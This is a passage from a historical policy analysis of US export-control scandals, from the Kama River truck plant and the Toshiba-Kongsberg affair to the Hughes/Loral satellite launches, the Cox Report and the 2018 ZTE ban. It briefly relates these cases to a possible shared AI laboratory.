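In February 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should shift from finished products to design and manufacturing know-how, and to the key machines for making and testing products. The Bucy report reasoned that a country that buys a finished product usually learns little about how to make it. It also held that a transfer works best when the seller stays involved, so it treated as riskiest the sale of complete factories, licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, and training that kept buyer and seller in long contact. A shared AI laboratory would clearly belong in this category.

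The task force wanted to block sales of technology that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer, and to allow sales that offered smaller improvements unless both countries were developing along the same path. It doubted that safeguards would work once the buyer had the know-how.

Soviet managers had few incentives to adopt new methods, and Western know-how often stayed in the factory that had bought it. For example, after buying a car plant on the Volga from the West, the Soviets were still negotiating with Western firms to modernize other car plants. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment doubted that any list of critical technologies could replace judgment about particular sales, since the same item might be harmless in one factory and important in another.

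The biggest fight of these years was over a finished product. Control Data, a Minnesota company, wanted to sell the Soviets a $13 million Cyber 76, one of the most powerful computers in the world, for a weather-forecasting programme sponsored by the United Nations. The company's technicians would maintain the machine, and its software would raise an alarm if anyone tried to use it for another purpose. Pentagon scientists were unconvinced. According to Time, the American military used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, break codes and track Soviet submarines.

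Robert Dornan, a Republican congressman, collected signatures from more than 300 House members against the sale. His ally Miles Costick (1977), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described computers of this kind as critical to effective weapons and sophisticated intelligence work. President Carter at first favoured the deal but changed his mind, and the Commerce Department refused the licence in 1977.

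The refusal spared Carter a confrontation with a large majority of the House. It is hard to say how much that influenced him, because his own Defense Department gave him a respectable reason to refuse. By the Bucy report's reasoning, a single computer in the care of American technicians was less worrying than a factory full of machine tools. But the report also treated some products as dangerous in themselves, and a computer that could help design weapons could reasonably be counted among them.

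### Kama River and the 1979 Act

The Soviet Union began building the world's largest truck plant on the Kama River, east of Moscow, around the start of the 1970s. In 1970, Henry Ford II declined an invitation to help after the Defense Secretary publicly criticized the idea. Nixon later decided that American firms should take part, and the plant opened in 1976. Multinational Monitor (1982) quotes an estimate that American firms supplied about a third of the plant's equipment, including an IBM computer that ran the foundry.

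Officials worried mostly that the Soviets would use the computer for weapons research. An interagency group devised ten safeguards, which relied on the company's staff to watch how the plant used the machine. The company objected that Soviet police could charge an employee with spying for carrying records of that use. The two sides agreed that a plant representative would send the American embassy monthly reports, which the company would countersign. The reports arrived as huge computer printouts, and OTA thought that officials did no more than spot-check them. Commerce later lost the licence itself.

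The American agreement placed no similar restriction on who could use the trucks, so the Soviet army was free to take as many as it wanted.

By spring 1979, members of Congress were hearing in closed session that the plant was making military trucks. Lawrence Brady, a senior official in the Commerce Department office that issued licences, told a House subcommittee that the control system was "a total shambles". Brady soon left the department, but President Reagan brought him back in 1981 to oversee export controls.

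Congress was rewriting the export law at the time. Dornan and his allies backed a bill that would have given the Pentagon the main say over which technologies to control, and would have banned exports of critical ones to communist countries. Jonathan Bingham, a New York Democrat, wanted faster decisions and fewer controls. The Export Administration Act that passed in September was much closer to Bingham's bill. It left the Commerce Department in charge, set deadlines for decisions, and created a licence that could cover many shipments to the same buyer. Officials normally had to stop requiring an individual licence for a product if foreign firms freely sold an equivalent, though the president could override this.

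The critics won some provisions too. The Pentagon would draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, as the Bucy report had suggested, and the Defense Secretary could appeal any licensing decision to the president. Commerce could also cut off a buyer that diverted civilian goods to military use. An essay in Phenomenal World (2021) concludes that the Pentagon changed how the issue was debated, though it did not win control of licensing.

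Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. A confidential Commerce memorandum of 31 December reported that they were using Kama trucks, which had been built with American technology, and the memorandum reached the *New York Times* within days. Farnsworth (1980), in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations*, described a heated argument inside the administration over whether to revoke two licences for computer spare parts. In April 1980 an IBM shareholder proposed that the company stop trading with the Soviet Union.

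The CIA's *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* confirms that the trucks helped the Soviet military. The CIA estimated that the armed forces received about 14,000 of them between 1976 and 1981, and 45,000 to 65,000 by the end of 1984. Most were therefore delivered after the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan, which made the trucks famous. At full capacity, the plant would send 20% to 30% of its output to the military, roughly the same share as the military took of all Soviet trucks. The Kama trucks improved and expanded the army's transport, but the army had other trucks and could have invaded Afghanistan without the ones from Kama.

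### Whether technology brought down détente

The trade side of détente failed early, in January 1975, when Moscow rejected its trade agreement with the United States. Technology was a minor part of that dispute. Other cooperation continued, including the joint Apollo–Soyuz space flight that July.

Soviet conduct damaged détente more than technology sales did. Americans watched the Soviets arm the Arab side in the 1973 war, tolerate North Vietnam's breach of the Paris peace accords, support Cuban troops in Africa and build up their own forces. By March 1976 Ford had stopped using the word "détente" because Ronald Reagan was attacking the policy in the Republican primaries. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended détente. Carter responded by asking the Senate to put SALT II aside. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981) recounts that he also cancelled contracts for 17 million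 tons of grain.

The technology scandals gave opponents of détente vivid examples, but their case rested mainly on Soviet conduct. If the Soviets had not invaded Afghanistan, probably only subcommittees would have concerned themselves with the Kama trucks. The scandals also did little identifiable harm to the presidents who had approved the sales. Ford lost narrowly in 1976 and Carter heavily in 1980, but in both elections the weak economy and other problems mattered more to voters.

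The Soviets' gains are harder to judge. Western equipment helped their chemical and vehicle industries a good deal, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that most industries that imported technology had not substantially narrowed the gap with the West in 15 years. The military may have done better, since it had first claim on the best people and equipment.

Public anger was a poor guide to which exports were dangerous. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed the sale of five oil-exploration systems whose processors could also help detect submarines. The US Navy had recognized the military value of such processors almost at once, but no official reviewing the sale noticed it, and the government took eight years to put the processors on its control list. The sale never became as famous as the trucks, although it was the only one of the eight disputed cases GAO examined in which nobody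 had considered the military risk.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The largest scandal over Western technology came in 1987 and involved companies from two allied countries, Japan and Norway. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, had sold the Soviets eight large computer-controlled milling machines. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could make smoother, and therefore quieter, submarine propellers. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so the companies described the equipment to their governments as a simpler type. An employee of a Japanese trading firm that had worked on the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and the American press was covering it by early 1987.

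Members of Congress were furious, partly because the United States was already quarrelling with Japan over its trade surplus. Several House members smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from both parent companies. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. The Reagan administration and American firms that relied on Toshiba parts lobbied against a broad ban, and Congress passed a milder law in 1988. For three years, it barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from selling to the United States and barred their parent companies from most federal contracts.

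Reagan had not approved the sale, and it did not hurt him politically. Japan and Norway tightened their export controls, and a Japanese court convicted two Toshiba Machine executives and gave them suspended sentences.

Some American officials said that restoring the US Navy's advantage would cost tens of billions of dollars. But Soviet submarines had started to become quieter in the late 1970s, before the first Toshiba machine arrived, and a propeller is only one source of noise. Engineers also have to isolate the pumps and turbines from the hull. Norwegian investigators found that other West European firms had also sold the Soviets advanced machine tools. The Toshiba machines probably helped Soviet shipyards make better propellers faster. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, may have helped the Soviets more by revealing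 how easily the US Navy could hear their submarines.

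## Satellite launches in China and the Cox Report, 1995–1999

In September 1988, a year after the Toshiba scandal, the Reagan administration told Congress that it would let American satellites fly on Chinese rockets. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton continued the policy. The policy became a scandal in 1998, when the press reported that two American satellite makers had helped Chinese engineers find out why a rocket had crashed. Congress responded by tightening control over American satellite exports to every country, including allies.

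### Why American satellites flew on Chinese rockets

In the early 1980s the US government and American satellite companies planned to rely mainly on the space shuttle, and rocket makers wound down production. After Challenger exploded in January 1986, the companies had to look abroad for launches. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) noted in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critical review for a Stanford University research centre, that an American launch came to cost two to four times as much as a Chinese or Russian one. Beijing also commonly demanded launch contracts from firms that wanted to sell telecommunications services in China, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999). Even so, China's share of these launches averaged only about 10% between 1988 and 1998.

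Reagan's officials wanted to support an industry that the United States dominated, and they saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. But the Chinese company that sold the launches belonged to the state group that built China's missiles. Its Long March rockets also shared components with the CSS-4, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States.

After Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, each launch required an export licence and a presidential waiver of the sanctions that Congress had imposed on China. To grant the waiver, the president had to declare the launch to be in the national interest. Bush signed three of these waivers and Clinton ten. Preparing a launch involved one to three years of meetings between American and Chinese engineers. The Americans could share "form, fit and function" data, which the Chinese needed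 to attach the satellite to the rocket. Defense Department monitors attended the meetings to stop them from sharing more.

In 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved satellites without militarily sensitive features from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. Commerce did not think its licences required monitors, but the State and Defense Departments did. Three satellites made by Hughes Electronics were launched without monitoring before President Clinton settled the question in late 1996.

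### What Hughes and Loral told Chinese engineers

Two of those launches failed. On 26 January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed Hughes's Apstar-2, and in August 1996 a rocket left Hughes's Chinasat-7 in the wrong orbit. Congress later investigated the 1995 failure. The same model of rocket had destroyed another Hughes satellite in 1992. Hughes blamed the fairing, the nose cone that shields a satellite during the climb, while the Chinese blamed the satellite. Insurers wanted an explanation, so Hughes spent about six months investigating and met repeatedly with Chinese engineers. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, reports that the Defense Department later concluded from the documents that Hughes had pointed out serious flaws in how the Chinese calculated the forces on the fairing. The department also concluded that Hughes had shown them how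 to improve their "coupled loads analysis", which checks whether a rocket and its cargo will survive the stresses of flight. A single licensing officer at Commerce approved the release of Hughes's written report without consulting State or Defense.

On 15 February 1996 another Long March rocket, carrying the Loral-built Intelsat 708 satellite, veered off course and crashed into a village. China reported six deaths, but the true number was probably higher. Insurers insisted that outside experts check the Chinese investigation before any more launches. Wah Lim, a senior Loral engineer, chaired the review panel, which included staff from Hughes and other companies. The panel met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing, with no American monitors present.

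The Chinese had traced the crash to the inner frame of the rocket's guidance unit. The panel noticed that this did not match the flight data and suggested examining the follow-up frame instead. According to Johnston and colleagues, Chinese engineers began investigating that frame about ten days after receiving the panel's preliminary report, and in October they confirmed that it had failed. Loral had faxed them the report without asking the State Department. When Loral's executives found out, they reported the lapse to the government themselves.

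Chinese engineers learned how to find faults during the two reviews by working alongside people who were good at it, though neither review gave China a new component. The Bucy report had warned in 1976 about this kind of prolonged contact.

### How better rockets could mean better missiles

The CIA compared 11 categories of technology in space rockets and ballistic missiles. It found that six were the same, including engines and propellants, and that four were similar, including guidance. Only the warhead was unique to missiles.

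Reliability is valuable to a country with few missiles, and China had about 20 that could reach the United States. If, hypothetically, 80% of them would have worked in a war, raising that to 90% would have been worth as much to China as building two or three more.

The specific repairs probably mattered less to the military than the method of diagnosing failures. A warhead does not need the bulky fairing that a satellite does, and a missile on a truck faces different stresses from a rocket on a launch pad. In a 1998 review, several government agencies were most concerned that China had seen how Western engineers diagnose failures, which could improve all its rockets and missiles. Even the Stanford critics agreed that the example of rigorous fault analysis might help China design future missiles.

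China's rockets became more reliable. Between October 1996 and the end of 2002, China reported 27 successful launches in a row. If each launch had still had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of such a run would have been about 6%. But China had strong commercial reasons to fix its rockets anyway, and the 44 corrections it reported to insurers in 1997 were only partly a response to the Loral panel.

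### From a licensing dispute to a scandal

American law blocked exports of Munitions List items to countries under sanctions for spreading missile technology. In August 1993 the United States imposed such sanctions on China for sending missile equipment to Pakistan, and satellite makers, especially Hughes, lobbied for an exemption. The Commerce Department wanted control over all commercial satellite exports. Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided in October 1995 that the State Department should keep its share of that control, but Clinton overruled him on 12 March 1996. Clinton's decision came less than a month after the Intelsat crash and just after the United States had sent aircraft carriers to waters near Taiwan in response to Chinese missile tests.

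The transfer of satellite licensing from State to Commerce took effect in November 1996, months after both accident reviews had ended, so it could not have caused either leak. Hughes had shared its findings under the rules Bush made in 1992, and Loral's satellite had a State Department licence. Clinton also let Defense monitor every launch campaign from then on, which closed the gap in monitoring that Bush's rules had opened. But State and Defense could no longer block a satellite licence by themselves, and neither ever appealed a Commerce decision.

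In 1997 Air Force and Pentagon analysts concluded in classified reports that Loral and Hughes had harmed national security. The CIA did not share their concern at the time. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation that September. In February 1998 Clinton had to decide whether to waive sanctions for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8. State recommended the waiver and Defense agreed, but Justice warned that it could seriously damage any prosecution of Loral. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, passed the warning on to him in a memorandum, and Clinton signed the waiver six days later.

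The *New York Times* reported the investigation and the waiver in April. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, which suggested a motive for the waiver. On 15 May the newspaper added that Johnny Chung, a Democratic fundraiser, had told investigators that a Chinese aerospace executive gave him $300,000 to donate to Clinton's re-election campaign.

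Five days later the House attached several restrictions to the annual defense authorization bill. The Senate's version had no satellite restrictions, and the final law was milder than what the House had voted for:

| House amendment, May 1998 | Vote | Final law, October 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban American help in investigating Chinese launch failures | 414–7 | Such help requires a licence |
| Ban transfers of missile technology to China | 412–6 | The president must first certify that a transfer will not measurably improve Chinese missiles |
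| Ban satellite exports to China | 364–54 | Satellites return to the Munitions List, and the president must justify each waiver in detail |

### The Cox Committee and its findings

On 18 June 1998 the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee of five Republicans and four Democrats. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired it. In the autumn the committee widened its inquiry to include espionage at American nuclear weapons laboratories. On 30 December it unanimously approved a classified report of about 700 pages, then argued with the White House for months over how much to publish. A declassified version came out on 25 May 1999.

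The Cox Committee concluded that China had sought advanced American technology for at least 20 years, and that its success had harmed national security. It found that Hughes had illegally recommended improvements to the fairing in 1993 and 1995, and that Loral and Hughes had "deliberately acted without the legally required license" in 1996. It judged that the guidance system reviewed by the Loral panel could be adapted for a new Chinese mobile ICBM. It reported that China had stolen design information on American nuclear warheads. Most of its 38 recommendations were about tighter export controls and better security at the laboratories.

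The committee approved the report unanimously, but some members disagreed sharply with parts of it. John Spratt, a Democratic member, accepted that security had been too weak but objected to several passages, including the claim that stolen secrets had given China warhead designs on a par with America's. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, Spratt wrote that the committee learned of the warhead losses late and did not have time to check the testimony with weapons experts. The committee's senior Democrat, Norm Dicks, called the report a worst-case scenario. The nuclear claims still got most of the public attention, though they took up only about 35 of the published report's 900 pages.

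### What investigators established about harm and donations

Several of the most alarming allegations did not survive investigation:

| Allegation | What investigators found | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
| China may have obtained American encryption equipment from the Intelsat crash | The explosion most likely destroyed it | Cox Committee |
| Motorola helped China design a device that could release several warheads | China designed the device itself, to release Motorola's satellites | Cox Committee |
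| Hughes and Loral improved the range, payload and accuracy of Chinese missiles | China may have gained reliability, but none of these | Cox Committee, in Spratt's account |
| American advice had already improved China's nuclear missiles | No evidence of American technology in its deployed ICBMs | Senate Intelligence Committee |
| Schwartz's donations bought the Chinasat-8 waiver | No evidence of corrupt influence | Justice Department |
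| Chinese donations affected American policy | No intelligence showing that they did | Senate Intelligence Committee |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved its findings by 16 votes to 1. It believed that the advice enabled China to improve its missiles, but that help from other countries had probably mattered more. China had also built most of its ICBM force before the first American satellite arrived. The intelligence agencies eventually agreed that the Loral panel's advice could make China's space rockets more reliable, but they did not agree on whether China had used it.

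Schwartz had given the Democratic National Committee $1.5 million, according to Senator Arlen Specter. Charles LaBella, who led the Justice Department's campaign finance task force, wrote in 1998 that the allegations against Schwartz probably did not merit any investigation. He still wanted an independent prosecutor to handle them because they involved the president, but Attorney General Janet Reno refused. In Chung's case, the FBI could trace only about $20,000 of the $300,000 to the Democratic National Committee. Chung had spent most of the rest on himself, including on his mortgage.

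The Cox Committee largely did not address the donations. This annoyed the conservative group Judicial Watch, which argued in *Cox Report Falls Short* (1999) that the committee had sacrificed toughness for bipartisanship.

### The Stanford critique

Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert and aerospace executive, wrote the Stanford review's chapter on missiles. He accused the committee of presuming guilt and assuming that China had benefited militarily. The committee admitted that it had found no witness to a transfer of controlled technology at the launch sites, but warned readers not to infer that none had taken place. Franklin also thought the Chinese might have found the guidance fault on their own, since they had suspected the right part early. He thought it unclear whether the companies had needed a further licence. The State Department, which enforced the rules, later disagreed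 with him on that point.

Marco Di Capua, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described the little-noticed loss of cooperation between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories. Since the mid-1990s the laboratories had worked together on guarding nuclear materials and verifying arms control treaties. Several government agencies approved every topic, counterintelligence staff watched the exchanges, and only two people worked on the programme at each of the three American laboratories. In February 1999, after the White House had released some of the Cox Committee's conclusions, the Chinese began postponing and cancelling joint work.

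Di Capua's laboratory took part in the programme, so he had a reason to defend it. But the committee offered no evidence that secrets had leaked through these exchanges. The exchanges resembled a joint AI safety project much more closely than the satellite launches did, and close supervision did not protect them from a scandal that had started elsewhere.

Nicholas Rostow of Cox's office replied to the Stanford scholars in *The "Panofsky" Critique and the Cox Committee Report*, which appears in the Project on Defense Alternatives' reading list, *The Cox Report*. The scholars had conceded that the committee might have had evidence it could not declassify.

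### What the companies and the industry lost

The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without prosecuting either company. The State Department reached civil settlements with both, and with Lockheed Martin over a separate assessment of a Chinese rocket motor. Lockheed Martin agreed to a $13 million penalty in 2000, Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. Fines made up $42 million of the $65 million total, and the companies spent or agreed to spend the rest on their own export compliance.

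Hughes and Loral lost satellite business. In February 1999 the administration refused to let Hughes export a satellite in a $450 million deal because the Chinese military might use it. Loral never got a licence for Chinasat-8. The State Department held the application until January 2001, then returned it without a decision. China carried out four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999, and none in the next three years. The backlash was only part of the reason for this decline, because the United States also imposed new missile sanctions on China in September 2001.

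Satellites went back to the Munitions List on 15 March 1999. The industry's trade association argued that this hurt American firms everywhere. By its count, the American share of orders for large communications satellites fell from 76% in 1997 to 45% in 2000, while European firms gained. Total orders, calculated from the same figures, rose from about 25 to 29, so weak demand cannot explain the drop. But 1997 was a peak year, the association was lobbying to reverse the law, and GAO found in 2001 that State and Commerce took similar times to process licences. American firms probably lost some sales because of the new rules, though fewer than the association's comparison suggests.

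Congress waited more than a decade to relax the rules. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013 let the president return control of commercial satellite exports to the Commerce Department, but still barred American companies from exporting such satellites to China or launching them there. By then the Wolf Amendment also restricted NASA's cooperation with China.

### What Clinton paid

Clinton lost control of the policy. He "strongly opposed" moving satellite licensing back to State, and Berger reportedly urged him to veto the change. But the change was part of the annual defence bill, which Clinton signed on 17 October 1998, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. The White House then drafted an order to preserve some of Commerce's power, but dropped it after the chairmen of six congressional committees warned Clinton not to defy the law. Defense gained the power to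 veto satellite licences, and Commerce could not appeal its vetoes.

There is little evidence that the controversy hurt Clinton personally. His approval rating stayed above 60% for most of 1998, and the Democrats gained House seats that November. The House impeached him in December, but for trying to conceal an affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. That scandal may have protected him from this one by taking up most of the public's attention, and the strong economy helped too. He could not run for president again in any case.

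## The ZTE export ban and its reversal, 2018

In April 2018 President Trump's Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from its American suppliers. A month later Trump promised to rescue the company, and members of both parties objected. Senators tried to restore the ban through the annual defence bill, which Congress had used twenty years earlier to take satellite licensing away from Clinton's Commerce Department. The Senate passed its version with the ban restored, but Trump kept his deal.

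### What ZTE had done

ZTE, based in Shenzhen, makes phones and telephone network equipment. In 2010 it won contracts to build networks in Iran that required American components, which the US embargo prohibited it from supplying. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions* describes how the company planned to buy the parts through "isolation companies" that would keep its name off the deals. ZTE packed the American parts in the same containers as its own products and left the American parts off the customs forms.

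ZTE paused its shipments to Iran after Reuters reported on them in 2012, then resumed them while assuring investigators that it had stopped. It also lied to its outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed on the false assurances. A team of about 13 employees removed the evidence from company databases, and ZTE set their email accounts to delete everything each night. In all, ZTE illegally sent Iran about $32 million of American goods, and it made 283 illegal shipments to North Korea.

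In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, $300 million of which the government suspended. The company also accepted a seven-year export ban that would take effect only if it broke the settlement.

In February 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checked up on ZTE, which had told the government in two letters that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 people involved in the scheme. ZTE had not sent the promised reprimands, and nearly all of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* quotes ZTE's defence that it would have been irrational to risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid docking some bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken foolish risks throughout the investigation. It also doubted that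 another $300 million would reform a company that had already paid $892 million and kept lying. BIS activated the ban on 15 April.

The 2018 order banning exports to ZTE cites the company's false statements about disciplining employees and no new sales to Iran or North Korea. Critics of Trump's reversal of the ban, however, often said that ZTE had twice been caught selling to those countries.

### How a denial order stopped the company

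The ban was a denial order, which is harsher than being put on the Entity List. An American firm can apply for a licence to supply a company on the Entity List, and BIS may grant it. A company under a denial order may not apply for a licence or use one, and it may not buy, receive, finance or service anything covered by American export rules. The order also binds other people and companies, so a distributor in another country that re-exported an American chip to ZTE would have broken the law, as would an American engineer who repaired ZTE's American-made equipment.

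American suppliers provided 25% to 30% of ZTE's components, worth about $2.6 billion a year, according to Fortune (2017). ZTE depended on them more than that share suggests, because it could not sell a phone without a processor and could not quickly replace the crucial chips it bought from Qualcomm and Intel. It also lost American software. *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, a note by the law firm Wiley, points out that the order blocked updates and patches for phones and network equipment that ZTE had already sold.

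ZTE kept operating until its stock of parts ran out. On 10 May, 25 days after the order, it announced that it had suspended all its major operations.

### Trump's rescue

Xi Jinping asked Trump for help, and Beijing raised ZTE in trade talks with Washington. In *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, Trump (2018) announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business fast". "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. His opponents could quote that reason against him for months.

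Trump's message also undercut his own officials. In April the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) had described the ban as a regulatory action unrelated to trade, but Trump then made it part of the trade talks. Brian Fleming, a trade lawyer and former Justice Department official, told Axios that lawyers could no longer be sure a settlement with the government would not be "blown up on Twitter".

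Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced a new settlement on 7 June. It punished ZTE more heavily than the 2017 agreement had, but much less than the ban:

| | March 2017 settlement | April 2018 ban | June 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid | $892 million | Nothing more | Another $1 billion |
| Money at risk | $300 million, suspended | – | $400 million, held in escrow |
| American components | Allowed, with a seven-year ban suspended | Prohibited until March 2025 | Allowed, with a ten-year ban suspended |
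| Oversight | Audits and a monitor | – | Ten years of monitoring by a team that BIS chooses |
| Management | Promises to discipline staff | – | New board and senior managers |

ZTE paid the $1 billion in June and put the remaining $400 million in escrow in July, and Commerce then lifted the ban (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018).

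Ross defended the deal by stressing how severe the penalties were and saying that monitors inside the company would catch new violations faster. Trump gave diplomatic reasons: he wanted a trade agreement with China and Xi's help with North Korea, whose leader, Kim Jong Un, he met on 12 June. American suppliers would also have lost a large customer if ZTE had shut down.

### The Senate's attempt to restore the ban

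In May, before the settlement was final, the Senate Banking Committee voted 23 to 2 for a measure by Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, to stop the president from easing such penalties unless he first certified that the company was obeying American law. Senators put the measure in the defense authorization bill. Van Hollen said the administration then hurried to finish the deal before the bill could pass. "He got rolled," Van Hollen said of Trump, in Axios' *Senate acts to reverse Trump's deal to save ZTE* (2018).

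A rule against future leniency would have come too late, so Senators Chris Van Hollen and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote an amendment to undo the deal. Republicans Marco Rubio and Susan Collins and Democrats Chuck Schumer, Richard Blumenthal and Bill Nelson co-sponsored it. The text, which appears in Van Hollen's *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, would have reinstated the ban on the day the defense bill became law. Trump could have lifted it again only after certifying that ZTE had gone a year without breaking American law and was cooperating fully with investigators. The amendment also prohibited federal agencies from buying equipment from ZTE or Huawei, its larger Chinese competitor.

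The sponsors complained that ZTE had evaded sanctions and lied, and that letting it off would teach other companies that penalties were negotiable. They also worried that Beijing might use ZTE's equipment to spy on Americans. Schumer relied heavily on the spying argument when he explained to the Senate on 11 June why a dispute over export penalties belonged in a defence bill, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018). But the export ban did little about spying, because it stopped ZTE from buying American parts, and the danger Schumer described came from Americans buying ZTE's products.

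Ross went to the Capitol that evening to lobby against the amendment. Senate leaders included it anyway, in a package of changes that the bill's managers had agreed on. The Senate passed the defence bill, with the ban in it, by 85 to 10 on 18 June. The vote doesn't show how many senators would have supported putting ZTE out of business in a separate vote.

Trump met Republican lawmakers two days later. John Cornyn, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said afterwards that Trump wanted Congress to respect the deal and leave him free to negotiate with China over North Korea and other matters. Federal Times' *Trump, GOP fail to agree on divisive Chinese telecom* (2018) reports that Cotton attended but Rubio did not. Rubio said he had not been invited, adding, "I think they know I made up my mind already."

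White House officials told the lawmakers that they preferred the House's version of the defence bill, which restricted government purchases from ZTE but left the export deal in place. Schumer had praised Cornyn on the Senate floor nine days earlier as an ally on ZTE, but Cornyn now told reporters that government purchases were "much more sensitive" for national security than private ones (Radio Farda).

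### Why the amendment failed

The House and Senate had to agree on a single text, and their negotiators dropped the export ban on 19 July. The final bill, which Trump signed in August, limited what the federal government could buy from ZTE and Huawei. Rubio and Schumer accused their colleagues of caving in.

Congressional sources quoted in Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018) gave a technical explanation for not restoring the ban. The Congressional Budget Office had calculated that restoring it would cost the government $1.3 billion from the ZTE fine, which Congress would have had to find elsewhere. ZTE had already paid $1 billion by then, so the calculation presumably assumed a refund. One source believed the estimate was real but thought Democrats had been "happy to use CBO as cover" for not fighting harder. Congress was authorizing $716 billion in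 defence spending and could probably have found the money if its leaders had wanted the ban.

Attaching the ZTE ban to the defence bill made it harder for Trump to veto, but negotiators needed a text that both houses and the White House could accept, and they could trade the ban away for things they wanted more. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched* (2018) reports Rubio as saying that Republicans had given it up in return for a deal with the Treasury on a separate measure to tighten security reviews of foreign investment. That measure would affect many Chinese companies for years, so a senator worried about China could reasonably have preferred it to punishing one firm.

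The limits on government purchases made it easier for members of Congress to back down. They addressed the complaint about spying, at least for federal networks, and let members vote for a measure that was tough on ZTE. The limits did not address the complaint that the company had escaped its punishment.

Control of the White House probably mattered most. The satellite restrictions of 1998 had also started in only one house's bill, yet they became law in a milder form. Republicans controlled both chambers in both years, but in 1998 they were negotiating against a Democratic president, while in 2018 House Republicans did not want to undermine a president of their own party during trade talks. House members in 1998 had also voted on the satellite measures one by one, which made the measures awkward to abandon, whereas no senator had to cast a floor vote on ZTE alone.

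Trump also didn't need Congress to lift the ban. BIS had imposed it at its own discretion and could lift it the same way. To stop him, his opponents needed majorities in both houses and then his signature, or enough votes to override a veto. A president whose deal required new money or a new law would have been in a weaker position.

### What each side got out of it

The reversal allowed ZTE, which had almost 75,000 employees, to resume business and keep buying American components. Trump's concession lifted a penalty without giving ZTE access to any technology it couldn't have bought in March, before the ban. The ban also showed the Chinese government how quickly the United States could shut down a leading Chinese manufacturer, which gave China a strong reason to develop its own suppliers.

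The United States collected $1 billion and put monitors inside ZTE, but China made no visible concession in return. "It's all quid but no quo," said James Lewis, a former Commerce Department official, in Axios' *Behind Congress's cave on penalizing ZTE* (2018). Lewis thought Trump should have asked China to approve Qualcomm's purchase of the chipmaker NXP. Qualcomm gave up on the purchase later that week because China had not approved it. The trade talks had already broken down, and in July the United States imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods.

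Rubio had warned in June that giving in would lead China to "see us as bluffers". His warning resembles Fearon's account of why empty threats hurt the leaders who make them, except that Rubio was worried about what Beijing would think rather than what voters would do. In Crowell & Moring's *US lawmakers’ opposition to ZTE deal may have unintended silver lining* (2018), Mario Mancuso, a former Commerce Department official, argued that the Senate's opposition helped Trump by reminding the Chinese how few friends they had in Congress, and therefore how much they needed him. The theory was sensible, but there is no sign that Trump got anything from Beijing by using it.

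The deal did not noticeably hurt Trump with voters. No major pollster seems to have asked about it, so the evidence is indirect. The Harvard-Harris Poll (2018) found that 45% of registered voters approved of him in May, compared with 44% in April. Pew Research Center (2018) put his approval among all adults at 40% in June, little changed from earlier in the year.

These polls could easily have missed a small effect. If only a quarter of voters had heard of the ZTE deal and reacted as strongly as Mattes and Weeks's respondents did to a conciliatory hawk (12 points), disapproval would have risen by about 3 points, which is within the normal variation between two polls of this size. Even Schumer did not expect ZTE to decide the midterm elections. He said in the speech attacking the deal that healthcare would be the biggest issue of 2018.

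Trump's experience is consistent with the idea that hawks can make concessions that doves cannot. He had built his reputation on confronting China over trade, and in June Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Voters Oppose Steel Tariff, Back China Levy* (2018) found that voters supported higher tariffs on Chinese products by 52% to 36%. It was hard to portray him as soft on China in general. But his reputation did not stop Republican senators from attacking the deal, and House Republicans saved it. Which party controlled the House might have decided the outcome whether the president was a hawk or a dove.

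## The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party

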